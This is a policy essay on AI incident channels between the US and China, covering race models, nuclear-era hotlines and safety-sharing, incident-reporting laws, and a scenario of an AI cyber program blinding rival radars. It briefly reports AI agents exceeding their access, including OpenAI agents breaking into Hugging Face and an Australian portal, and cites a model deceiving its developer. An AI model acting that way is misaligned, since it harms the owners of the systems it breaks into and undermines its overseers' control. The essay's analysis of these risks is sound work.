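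### When openness makes a race safer

Even if A could reveal its capabilities without weakening its defences, the knowledge might change how carefully both states behave. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, study this with a model that adds luck to the one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Two states again trade safety for speed, and the winner's safety level is still the chance that its technology works, but the better performer no longer always wins. If k is a state's performance (its capability minus its safety level), A wins with probability

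1 / (1 + exp(−m(k_A − k_B))).

Emery-Xu and colleagues call m decisiveness, meaning how reliably the better performer wins. If A leads by 0.1 in performance, it wins 52 per cent of the time when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 10, and almost always when m is 100. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly increases the chance of winning.

Learning each other's capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the gap between the states. With m = 10 and an enmity of 1, the model implies that two states that know they are equal will each choose a safety level of 0.2, which gives an 80 per cent risk of disaster. If both know that one of them leads by 0.5, the leader chooses about 0.49 and the laggard about 0.13, and the risk falls to 58 per cent because the leader is under less pressure to cut corners.

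Whether openness is safer on average depends on m. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate a case where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. In that case, it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities when m is below about 6, and safer for each to know only its own when m is higher. They suggest that m tends to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. American, German and Soviet physicists published important results on fission in open journals before the atomic bomb looked feasible, but stopped as the bomb came closer to being built.

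Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race to build intercontinental missiles as an example of secrecy doing harm. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built quickly because it thought it was far behind. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles to its own 40, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965. They argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had.

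The example fits the model only loosely. Khrushchev spread false information, whereas states in the model keep quiet. The United States also kept building missiles for years after it learned the truth, which suggests that ignorance was only part of the reason. And the evidence covers how many missiles it built, rather than how much safety it gave up to build them, which is the model's subject. Their example of the opposite effect is the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. It showed that the two countries were closely matched, which led Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme whose delays he had accepted.

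In the basic model, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, which fits a single great breakthrough better than two armies that are both running cyber programs. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also model a case in which the loser's safety level affects the risk. With full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, giving both states' safety equal weight halves the level that each chooses, unless it was already at the maximum. The level falls because each state bears the whole delay from its own tests but gets only part of the benefit. Sharing methods that make tests quicker should reduce this problem, though a state could also use the time saved to speed up its program.

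In an accident report, the fourth kind of information can therefore do harm even when B believes all of it. The gap between the United States and China looks narrow. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. If both governments think a small lead in military AI would decide a war, a report that revealed how capable A's program is could make the next accident more likely. In the model, a report that covered only the event and its cause would not have this effect.

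### What nuclear rivals shared

The history of nuclear weapons is a good test of whether rivals share safety information, because nuclear secrets were at least as valuable as any in AI. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, later called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO allies. The locks stop thieves and rogue officers from arming a weapon without the right code. An unauthorised Soviet launch could kill as many Americans as an authorised one, so the United States had an interest in Soviet locks too. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech at a conference in Michigan, where Soviet officials could learn of it.

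The speech revealed a method but very little about American weapons. It did not describe the circuits, which might have helped someone defeat the lock. The Soviet Union later had locks too, though it is hard to say how much the American hint contributed.

The United States was less willing to share nuclear safety technology with China in the 1990s. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, but the United States did not give China the locks it used on its nuclear weapons. The cooperation collapsed at the end of the decade, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China had come late to every part of the nuclear field and was eager to learn, while the United States led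 in all of it. That made cooperation attractive to both countries, but it also made it easy for American critics to see a safety exchange as teaching a rival.

The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since the attacks of September 2001 on helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. The help included helicopters, night-vision goggles and detection equipment, but not the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. American officials withheld these partly because they thought the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, and partly because of legal limits on helping another state's nuclear weapons programme. Pakistani officials, for their part, worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapon. Distrust of a safety technology may therefore be as strong in the government receiving it as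 in the one sharing it.

Jeffrey Ding compares these cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) and attributes the difference largely to the technology. Rival engineers could use a basic lock once they had heard the idea. More advanced locks were integrated with the warhead, so helping another state adopt them would have required long contact between weapons designers, who might have learned much else from each other. Such contact was possible with Russia after the Cold War, when scientists from American and Russian laboratories built trust by working together, but not with China or Pakistan.

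If Ding is right, competition should most harm the safety measures that need close cooperation. A could recommend in a speech that no program act on a foreign network without a person's approval, and B could adopt the rule the same day. Showing B how to test whether a particular model will obey that rule is much harder, because the test may have to be adapted to the model and B's engineers would want to see the test working.

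Even established cooperation can lapse. The United States and China opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit working on nuclear risks, says that strategic competition has since derailed official contact on the subject. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026, but not to negotiate for their governments.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

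In 2026, the United States is willing to share some safety methods but wants to protect its lead. In September, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 10 November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent was offering the third kind of information, and did not offer to reveal what American models can do.

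The same government was tightening its limits on Chinese AI. Days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Washington announced new restrictions on chip technology that Bessent's department had helped draft, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. After the meeting, Trump said it would be positive to have safeguards "at least on a minimal basis", according to the Czech translation in iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

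China's official position is more favorable to cooperation. Its ambassador, Xie Feng, said at the dinner where Bessent spoke that the two countries should expand cooperation in trade, technology and other fields, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). But the chip restrictions are meant to limit cooperation in technology. Beijing also has some grounds to suspect that safety talks are another way of holding it back. McGuire has written that such talks should aim for agreements likely to constrain China's AI development while modestly constraining American capabilities.

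In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose avoiding that suspicion by sharing information without negotiating. Experts from each government would describe how they test for a short list of dangers, such as cyber attacks and failures in critical infrastructure, and neither government would have to offer anything in return. Chip exports and access to American models would stay off the agenda. In April, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown software flaws, and refused a Chinese think tank's request to use it. MacCarthy and Schonander think such access would help China's defences but is politically impossible. They also warn against using the talks to press China to restrict its open-source models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to make China less competitive.

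An exchange without promises avoids much of Coe and Vaynman's problem, since neither side has to inspect the other for compliance. It would also be useful at this stage because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes, tests for AI models are new and largely unstandardised in both countries, and models keep changing after release. But each side would share only what it finds harmless. American sceptics think even this much dialogue could backfire, and Semafor reports that the argument does not divide neatly by party. In the case of the blinded radars, an exchange of tests might have made the accident less likely, but it would do little to convince B afterwards.

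### Hearing from one's own companies

A government cannot report an accident it has not heard about. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. OpenAI, for example, waited about four weeks after recording its breach of the Australian portal to tell Australia, and Washington might not have known during that time either.

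The United States has no general federal rule of this kind. According to Asia Society, CAISI has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of government, but its agreements with the companies are voluntary and it cannot stop a release. The order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. This access may help officials anticipate accidents, but the order doesn't require anyone to report one.

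Some US states have gone further. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. These laws were written to protect the public and are poorly suited to an international crisis. The Hainan crisis lasted less than 15 days. California's office may also forward a report to the federal government but does not have to.

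The definitions also leave gaps. California's covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that covertly broke into a foreign ministry's files but hurt nobody. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law would do little to inform the president of an accident in a military program. The president would depend on officers and contractors, some of whom may be reluctant to disclose an accident because they have to report progress every month.

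Chinese rules require faster reporting but mostly concern harm to networks in China. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. The Chinese government should therefore find out quickly if an American agent breaks into a Chinese power company. It might not find out if a Chinese company's agent breaks into an American one, because the Chinese company's own network could still be working normally.

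A separate Chinese rule from 2021 could make it harder for companies to explain an accident. Companies must report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and nobody may give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If such a flaw caused an accident abroad, a Chinese company could tell the victim that something had happened but might break the law by explaining why. The ministry could explain on the company's behalf, but it would have to choose between reassuring a rival and keeping secret a flaw that Chinese intelligence might want to use.

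Both governments also lack an obvious office to handle such reports. Asia Society finds that the agencies that understand advanced models have little authority, while those with authority often cannot evaluate a model themselves. In China, the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the armed forces split the responsibility. Secrecy between agencies could delay a report even if both presidents wanted to send it.

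### Can a leader afford to be open?

Bessent has argued that being ahead makes it easier to talk. He told CNBC in May 2026 that the United States could discuss AI with China "because we are in the lead", and said he did not think there would be talks if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The argument has some merit, because a leader can lose a little ground and still be ahead. The United States was also ahead when McNaughton described the locks in 1962, with several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union.

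But the United States was also far ahead of China in the 1990s and of Pakistan in the 2000s, and it withheld the locks from both. A lead may make sharing less risky without making a government willing to share. The leader also has the most secrets worth stealing, and a narrow lead is easy to lose. If Bessent means what he says, the talks depend on the United States staying ahead, which gives China little reason to rely on them. China would also have to share information while behind, which he implies the United States would not do.

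A stronger argument for openness, for leaders and followers alike, is that a government caught hiding an accident loses more than one that reports it. Suppose A loses 10 units through embarrassment and revealed secrets if it reports an accident, 40 if it is caught covering it up, and nothing if the cover-up succeeds. A should then report if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 25 per cent. When the accident has disabled B's servers, B already knows that it happened and could use its own logs to disprove a false explanation. But if A's program entered B's warning network and left without doing damage, B may never find out, so the threat of exposure is weakest for the accidents that B would learn most from hearing about.

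A Soviet accident in 1979 shows how much detection matters. Anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The government blamed contaminated meat, because the truth would have revealed a banned biological weapons programme. American officials suspected a leak within a year, but Moscow kept to its story until Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's role in 1992. The lie deepened Western distrust, but the officials who told it probably considered it a success because the programme survived for more than a decade.

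After the reactor explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing to other countries until instruments in Sweden detected the radiation two days later. It then became much more open. In August, its scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna an unusually detailed account, which improved the government's reputation. But they mostly blamed the operators and held back information about faults in the reactor's design that would have embarrassed Soviet engineers, so international investigators had to revise their conclusions in 1992.

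Chernobyl also led governments to adopt a convention in September 1986 that requires them to notify other states of a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross a border. The requirement covers reactors and other listed facilities and activities, but reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon remains voluntary.

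## What an agreed channel can and cannot do

The 1986 convention lets a government stay silent about an accident with a nuclear weapon, but some nuclear-armed rivals have separately promised to tell each other. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in 1971, and India and Pakistan in 2007. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up an incident channel, a line through which one government can tell the other about an accident involving AI. The case for having one goes like this:

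1. B will choose its response to the blinded radars before anyone can finish an investigation.
2. In that time, each government could tell the other something useful. B knows that its servers are failing, and A can find out which of its programs is responsible and switch it off.
3. A message helps only if it reaches the people who are deciding, in a form they understand and can trust to be genuine.
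4. Without preparation, it will probably arrive too late or in the wrong office.

An agreed channel lets the two governments reach a known counterpart quickly and in an agreed format, but it cannot prove that what they say is true. The first message would probably come from B, because A's government does not yet know that anything has happened.

### Three Cold War agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link for emergencies. The hotline had two teleprinter circuits, one by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup by radio through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language, so nobody had to interpret speech under pressure. Each also promised to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages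 promptly to its head of government.

In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft to the scene and told Moscow over the hotline that they were going only to investigate. He offered no proof, but Soviet ships were following the American fleet and could see whether the aircraft did anything else. Soviet leaders knew from the message what to look for before they had time to form their own theory about the flights.

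The 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War added a requirement that each government immediately tell the other about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could lead to war. The government that owns the weapon must try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each government must also give notice of any missile launch that will leave its territory in the other's direction.

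Another clause covers a situation very close to that of the blinded radars. Either government must notify the other if it detects signs of interference with its missile warning system, or with the communications that serve it, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty falls on the victim, and B would find it hard to fulfil because it would have to tell a possible attacker that the attack had worked.

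In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the two navies dealt with a more ordinary danger, which was that their captains kept harassing each other. The agreement has these main rules:

- Ships must keep far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision, even when one is watching the other.
- Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
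- Ships manoeuvring close together must use agreed signals.
- Each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- The navies exchange information about collisions through their attachés and meet every year to review how the rules are working.

Serious incidents became less common, and the annual meetings gave officers a place to complain without involving their leaders. But the rules could not prevent deliberate violations. In 1988 Soviet warships intentionally bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because Moscow objected to the American ships' route.

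### Messages that did not get through

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice on to the radar crews. To them, the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket fell into the sea about 24 minutes after launch. Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to a launch decision. A message from A to B's foreign ministry could fail as Norway's notice did if B's command post never saw it.

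Five years later, the United States and Russia agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow where their officers would share data from their warning systems. That data would have been closer to evidence than a message is, but the centre never opened.

The United States has complained that China does not answer calls in a crisis. Chinese ministers did not take calls after the Hainan collision in 2001. Beijing suspended the hotline between the two countries in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused calls about a suspected spy balloon over the United States, according to The Straits Times. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore the hotline but have made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

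Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, attributes the silence to the Chinese system, in which officials do not want to talk to the United States until the leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer", and junior officers have no authority to improvise. If she is right, a faster line would not make China answer sooner.

Chinese officials have also reportedly compared crisis hotlines to giving a seat belt to a speeding driver. They want American ships and aircraft to stay away from China's coast, not to operate there more safely. The same objection applies to AI, because a government that expects to be able to explain an accident may be more willing to field a poorly tested program. But if B's radars are already down, refusing to talk is a dangerous way to discourage such risks.

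### Proposals for AI

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international Autonomous Incidents Agreement in *AI and International Stability* (2021), and Kahn took up the idea in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023). The proposed agreement would adapt the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to uncrewed ships and aircraft. States would agree on how these should behave near each other's forces, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and consult after an incident, possibly through a hotline.

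The main attraction of agreed rules is that B could check compliance with its own radar. For example, a rule could require uncrewed ships to stay at least 500 metres from a warship. Such a rule would also make accidents easier to recognise, because one ship that breaks it once and then turns away looks different from ten ships that break it together.

The agreement would be much less useful for A's cyber defence program. Two navies meet in the open and both want to avoid collisions, but programs inside computer networks often operate secretly, and A may not want to admit that its program exists.

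Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026), which contains papers by Sisson and Jiang, addresses this case more directly. Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems by itself. He also wants protection for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare, along with a military hotline for AI incidents.

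Sisson and Jiang differ most over how much a shared rule has to spell out. Under Sisson's rule, an officer in A who had switched on the program and approved its instructions could say that a human had started every attack it later made. Jiang wants the governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they can't use the same words for different levels of autonomy. This would leave fewer loopholes, but the negotiations would take longer, and each side would have to reveal something about how its forces use AI.

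Either rule could fail in the opening scenario because nothing in A's program identified the servers as carrying radar data. To follow either rule reliably, the program would need a list of servers to avoid. B would have to supply that list, and A could also use it to choose targets. India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear facilities every January under an agreement not to attack them. But reactors are large and hard to hide, while the value of B's servers may depend on A not knowing where they are.

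Neither government has publicly endorsed Sisson's or Jiang's proposals.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but they did not set up any means of reporting an accident. The quotation is from the American wording, as quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026).

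After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, soybeans, beef and poultry but not AI. The omission suggests that the Americans did not yet consider the agreement an achievement worth publicizing, but it does not show that they disputed it.

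In trade talks with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, on 20 September, Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Six days later, both governments announced a channel.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's version. The seventh item provides for an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American text uses almost the same words but calls the technology "SI", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese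 text still refers to AI. The difference would matter only if someone later argued that an incident need not be reported because it involved an ordinary program rather than "super intelligence".

A separate paragraph after the eight items in the Chinese text promises that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". China therefore included the AI channel, but not the military memorandum, in its list of the presidents' agreements, and did not connect the two.

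US and Chinese military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for what China counts as the fourth meeting of their working group on crisis communication. They discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which summarises the Pentagon's statement. The Chinese defence ministry's statement, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), refers to avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation, but neither account mentions AI.

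The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November settled little in writing. The Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), reports that Xi called for guarding against AI risks and keeping AI under human control, and that the two sides will draw up an action plan for their relationship. It mentions neither the incident channel nor the memorandum. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), does not mention AI.

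The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A program that automatically blocks an intruder makes a military decision, but few officers would call it a major operation. The second version would therefore permit A's cyber defence program, which the first would rule out.

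VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains either version. Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The memorandum was still unfinished in November, when the South China Morning Post reported slow progress and differing views within the American administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). On 1 December the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month.

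### What the agreement leaves open

Lonergan treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes a rival's conduct easier to understand. It does not restrict either country's AI and has no means of verification. It is fair to judge the channel as a confidence-building measure, but even a modest hotline needs an operator and a reason to call, and neither government has publicly specified these.

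Bessent's proposed threshold for reporting an incident, a national security event, would clearly include the blinded radars, but it is less clear whether it would include an agent that enters a military supplier's network and leaves without doing damage. If the threshold is too high, A can decide that a worrying event does not qualify, and if it is too low, each side may receive hundreds of reports a year and stop reading them carefully. The channel's scope and operation were still unclear after Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

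Trade negotiators mainly coordinate the AI talks, as Fudan University noted in May, citing Reuters. They meet often and know each other, which helps them reach an agreement. But a treasury official can't switch off a military program or interpret a radar failure. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI, and no single American office has the same role. So either government might reasonably call an office that isn't responsible for answering.

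Jiang's hotline would let a government describe an AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option may be the most valuable, because a government with an agreed way to say it doesn't yet know what happened is under less pressure to guess. First explanations can change, as they did when India revised its explanation for its stray BrahMos missile and when OpenAI revised its account of its agents' motive for breaking into Hugging Face.

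The published text on the AI channel neither includes nor excludes military systems. The armed forces may prefer to use the memorandum, which might not cover AI, while the officials running the AI channel may know nothing about secret military programs. After an accident, neither channel might be used. Or both could carry conflicting messages, with one official blaming a company's agent while another denies that anything happened.

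### The blinded radars, minute by minute

Suppose A and B have settled all of this. Each has a duty officer awake at all hours, a short list of standard messages and the telephone numbers of people who can stop military programs. The times below are invented and rather optimistic:

| Minute | With a working channel | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A's program floods the servers, and B's command post loses its radar data | The same |
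| 2 | B traces the traffic to A and sends the addresses, marked as urgent | B traces the traffic to A and alerts its leaders |
| 4 | A's duty officer replies that he knows of no order and is investigating | B's diplomats look for somebody to call |
| 7 | A's cyber command finds the program and switches it off | A's government still knows nothing |
| 9 | The radar data returns and shows no missiles | B's leaders are deciding with a blank screen |
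| 60 | A reports that it has switched off every copy of the program | A's embassy is asking its capital for instructions |

The decisive event is at minute 9, when B's own radars show that no attack is coming. B does not have to trust A's message at minute 4, because the message only keeps the two sides in contact while A fixes the problem.

The sequence depends on B sending the addresses. B's officers may hesitate to tell a suspected attacker which servers matter. They could send the addresses without explaining what the servers do, but A's duty officer might then assume the servers belonged to an ordinary business and leave the problem until morning. With an agreed "urgent" label, B would not have to explain fully, but it would still reveal that the servers are important.

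A quick end to the attack is also evidence of A's intentions. Suppose B again starts with a 40 per cent suspicion that the attack is deliberate. With the channel, an honest A stops the traffic within ten minutes after 60 per cent of accidents. An attacker stops it within that time in only 3 per cent of cases, because it wants B to stay blind. If the traffic stops within ten minutes, B's suspicion falls to about 3 per cent, as low as after a full inspection in the earlier example. If the traffic continues, B's suspicion rises to about 62 per cent.

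Without a channel, an honest A might stop the traffic that quickly only 5 per cent of the time. B would then learn almost nothing if the traffic continued, and its suspicion would stay at about 41 per cent. A channel therefore makes things worse for an honest government that answers the call but cannot control its own program. It also does not help B recognise a deliberate test of its defences, since A might have planned to stop after ten minutes anyway.

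The real channel between Washington and Beijing might be much slower. If the warning had to pass from a Chinese radar unit through the military leadership, the foreign ministry, the trade team and the US Treasury before reaching American cyber forces, five hand-offs of five minutes each would take 25 minutes, about as long as an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. If B's cyber program retaliated within seconds, the two duty officers would have a second attack to deal with before they had discussed the first.

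### Lies and silence

Governments have used private channels to deceive. In October 1962 Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who carried messages between Khrushchev and Robert Kennedy, passed on an assurance that the Soviet Union was sending only defensive weapons to Cuba. The assurance was false, though Bolshakov seems not to have known. The Kennedys stopped relying on him, yet they agreed to the hotline eight months later. They evidently thought a channel could be useful even if Moscow might lie through it again.

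B can limit the damage by asking for actions it can check, such as stopping traffic or turning a ship around, and giving little weight to statements about intent. If A and B also exchange dozens of reports about minor incidents each year, and those reports prove accurate, A risks its reputation by lying about a major one. But an attacker planning a nuclear strike would not care about that reputation, so routine reporting protects B less against a lie meant to conceal such an attack than against smaller deceptions.

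Silence is probably the more serious problem for the United States and China. Once a channel exists, B will wonder why A isn't answering. If B knows that A needs days to agree on a reply, A's silence is weak evidence of hostility, but the channel is then useless in the first hour. One partial remedy is to let duty officers acknowledge a message and stop a program without asking their leaders. China's leaders would have to give that authority in advance, and Freeman's account suggests they would be reluctant to do so.

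Regular talks between navies may be a better model than talks between presidents, because officers who meet regularly can build habits that do not depend on a summit. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review their existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). But Beijing has suspended these talks before, including after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so they can stop when relations are worst.

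### The other pairs

The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, and the new channel would cover one of them. Many of the other pairs, such as Britain and France, hardly need a channel, and two pairs of rivals already have their own arrangements.

The United States and Russia have the most agreed channels. New START, the treaty that limited their deployed strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). The hotline, the 1971 agreement and the 1972 naval rules are separate from that treaty and remain formally in force. So does a 1989 agreement under which the two armed forces avoid interfering with each other's command networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment. In 2013 the two governments added a link for cyber incidents. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow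 against interfering in the American election, but Moscow continued to deny any interference. If an American program blinded Russian radars, the 1971 clause would cover it, even though the clause predates AI agents. The United States and China have no equivalent clause, and could adopt one without first agreeing on a definition of AI.

India and Pakistan have a hotline between their armies and several agreements, but the agreements are poorly suited to AI accidents. A 2005 agreement requires each country to give notice of ballistic missile tests, but it doesn't cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. A 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons that could spread radiation or lead to nuclear war, so it probably wouldn't cover a faulty program in a radar network. The army hotline has no such limits. On 10 May 2025, after four days of fighting, Pakistan's director of military operations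 used it to call his Indian counterpart, and they agreed that both sides would stop firing within two hours.
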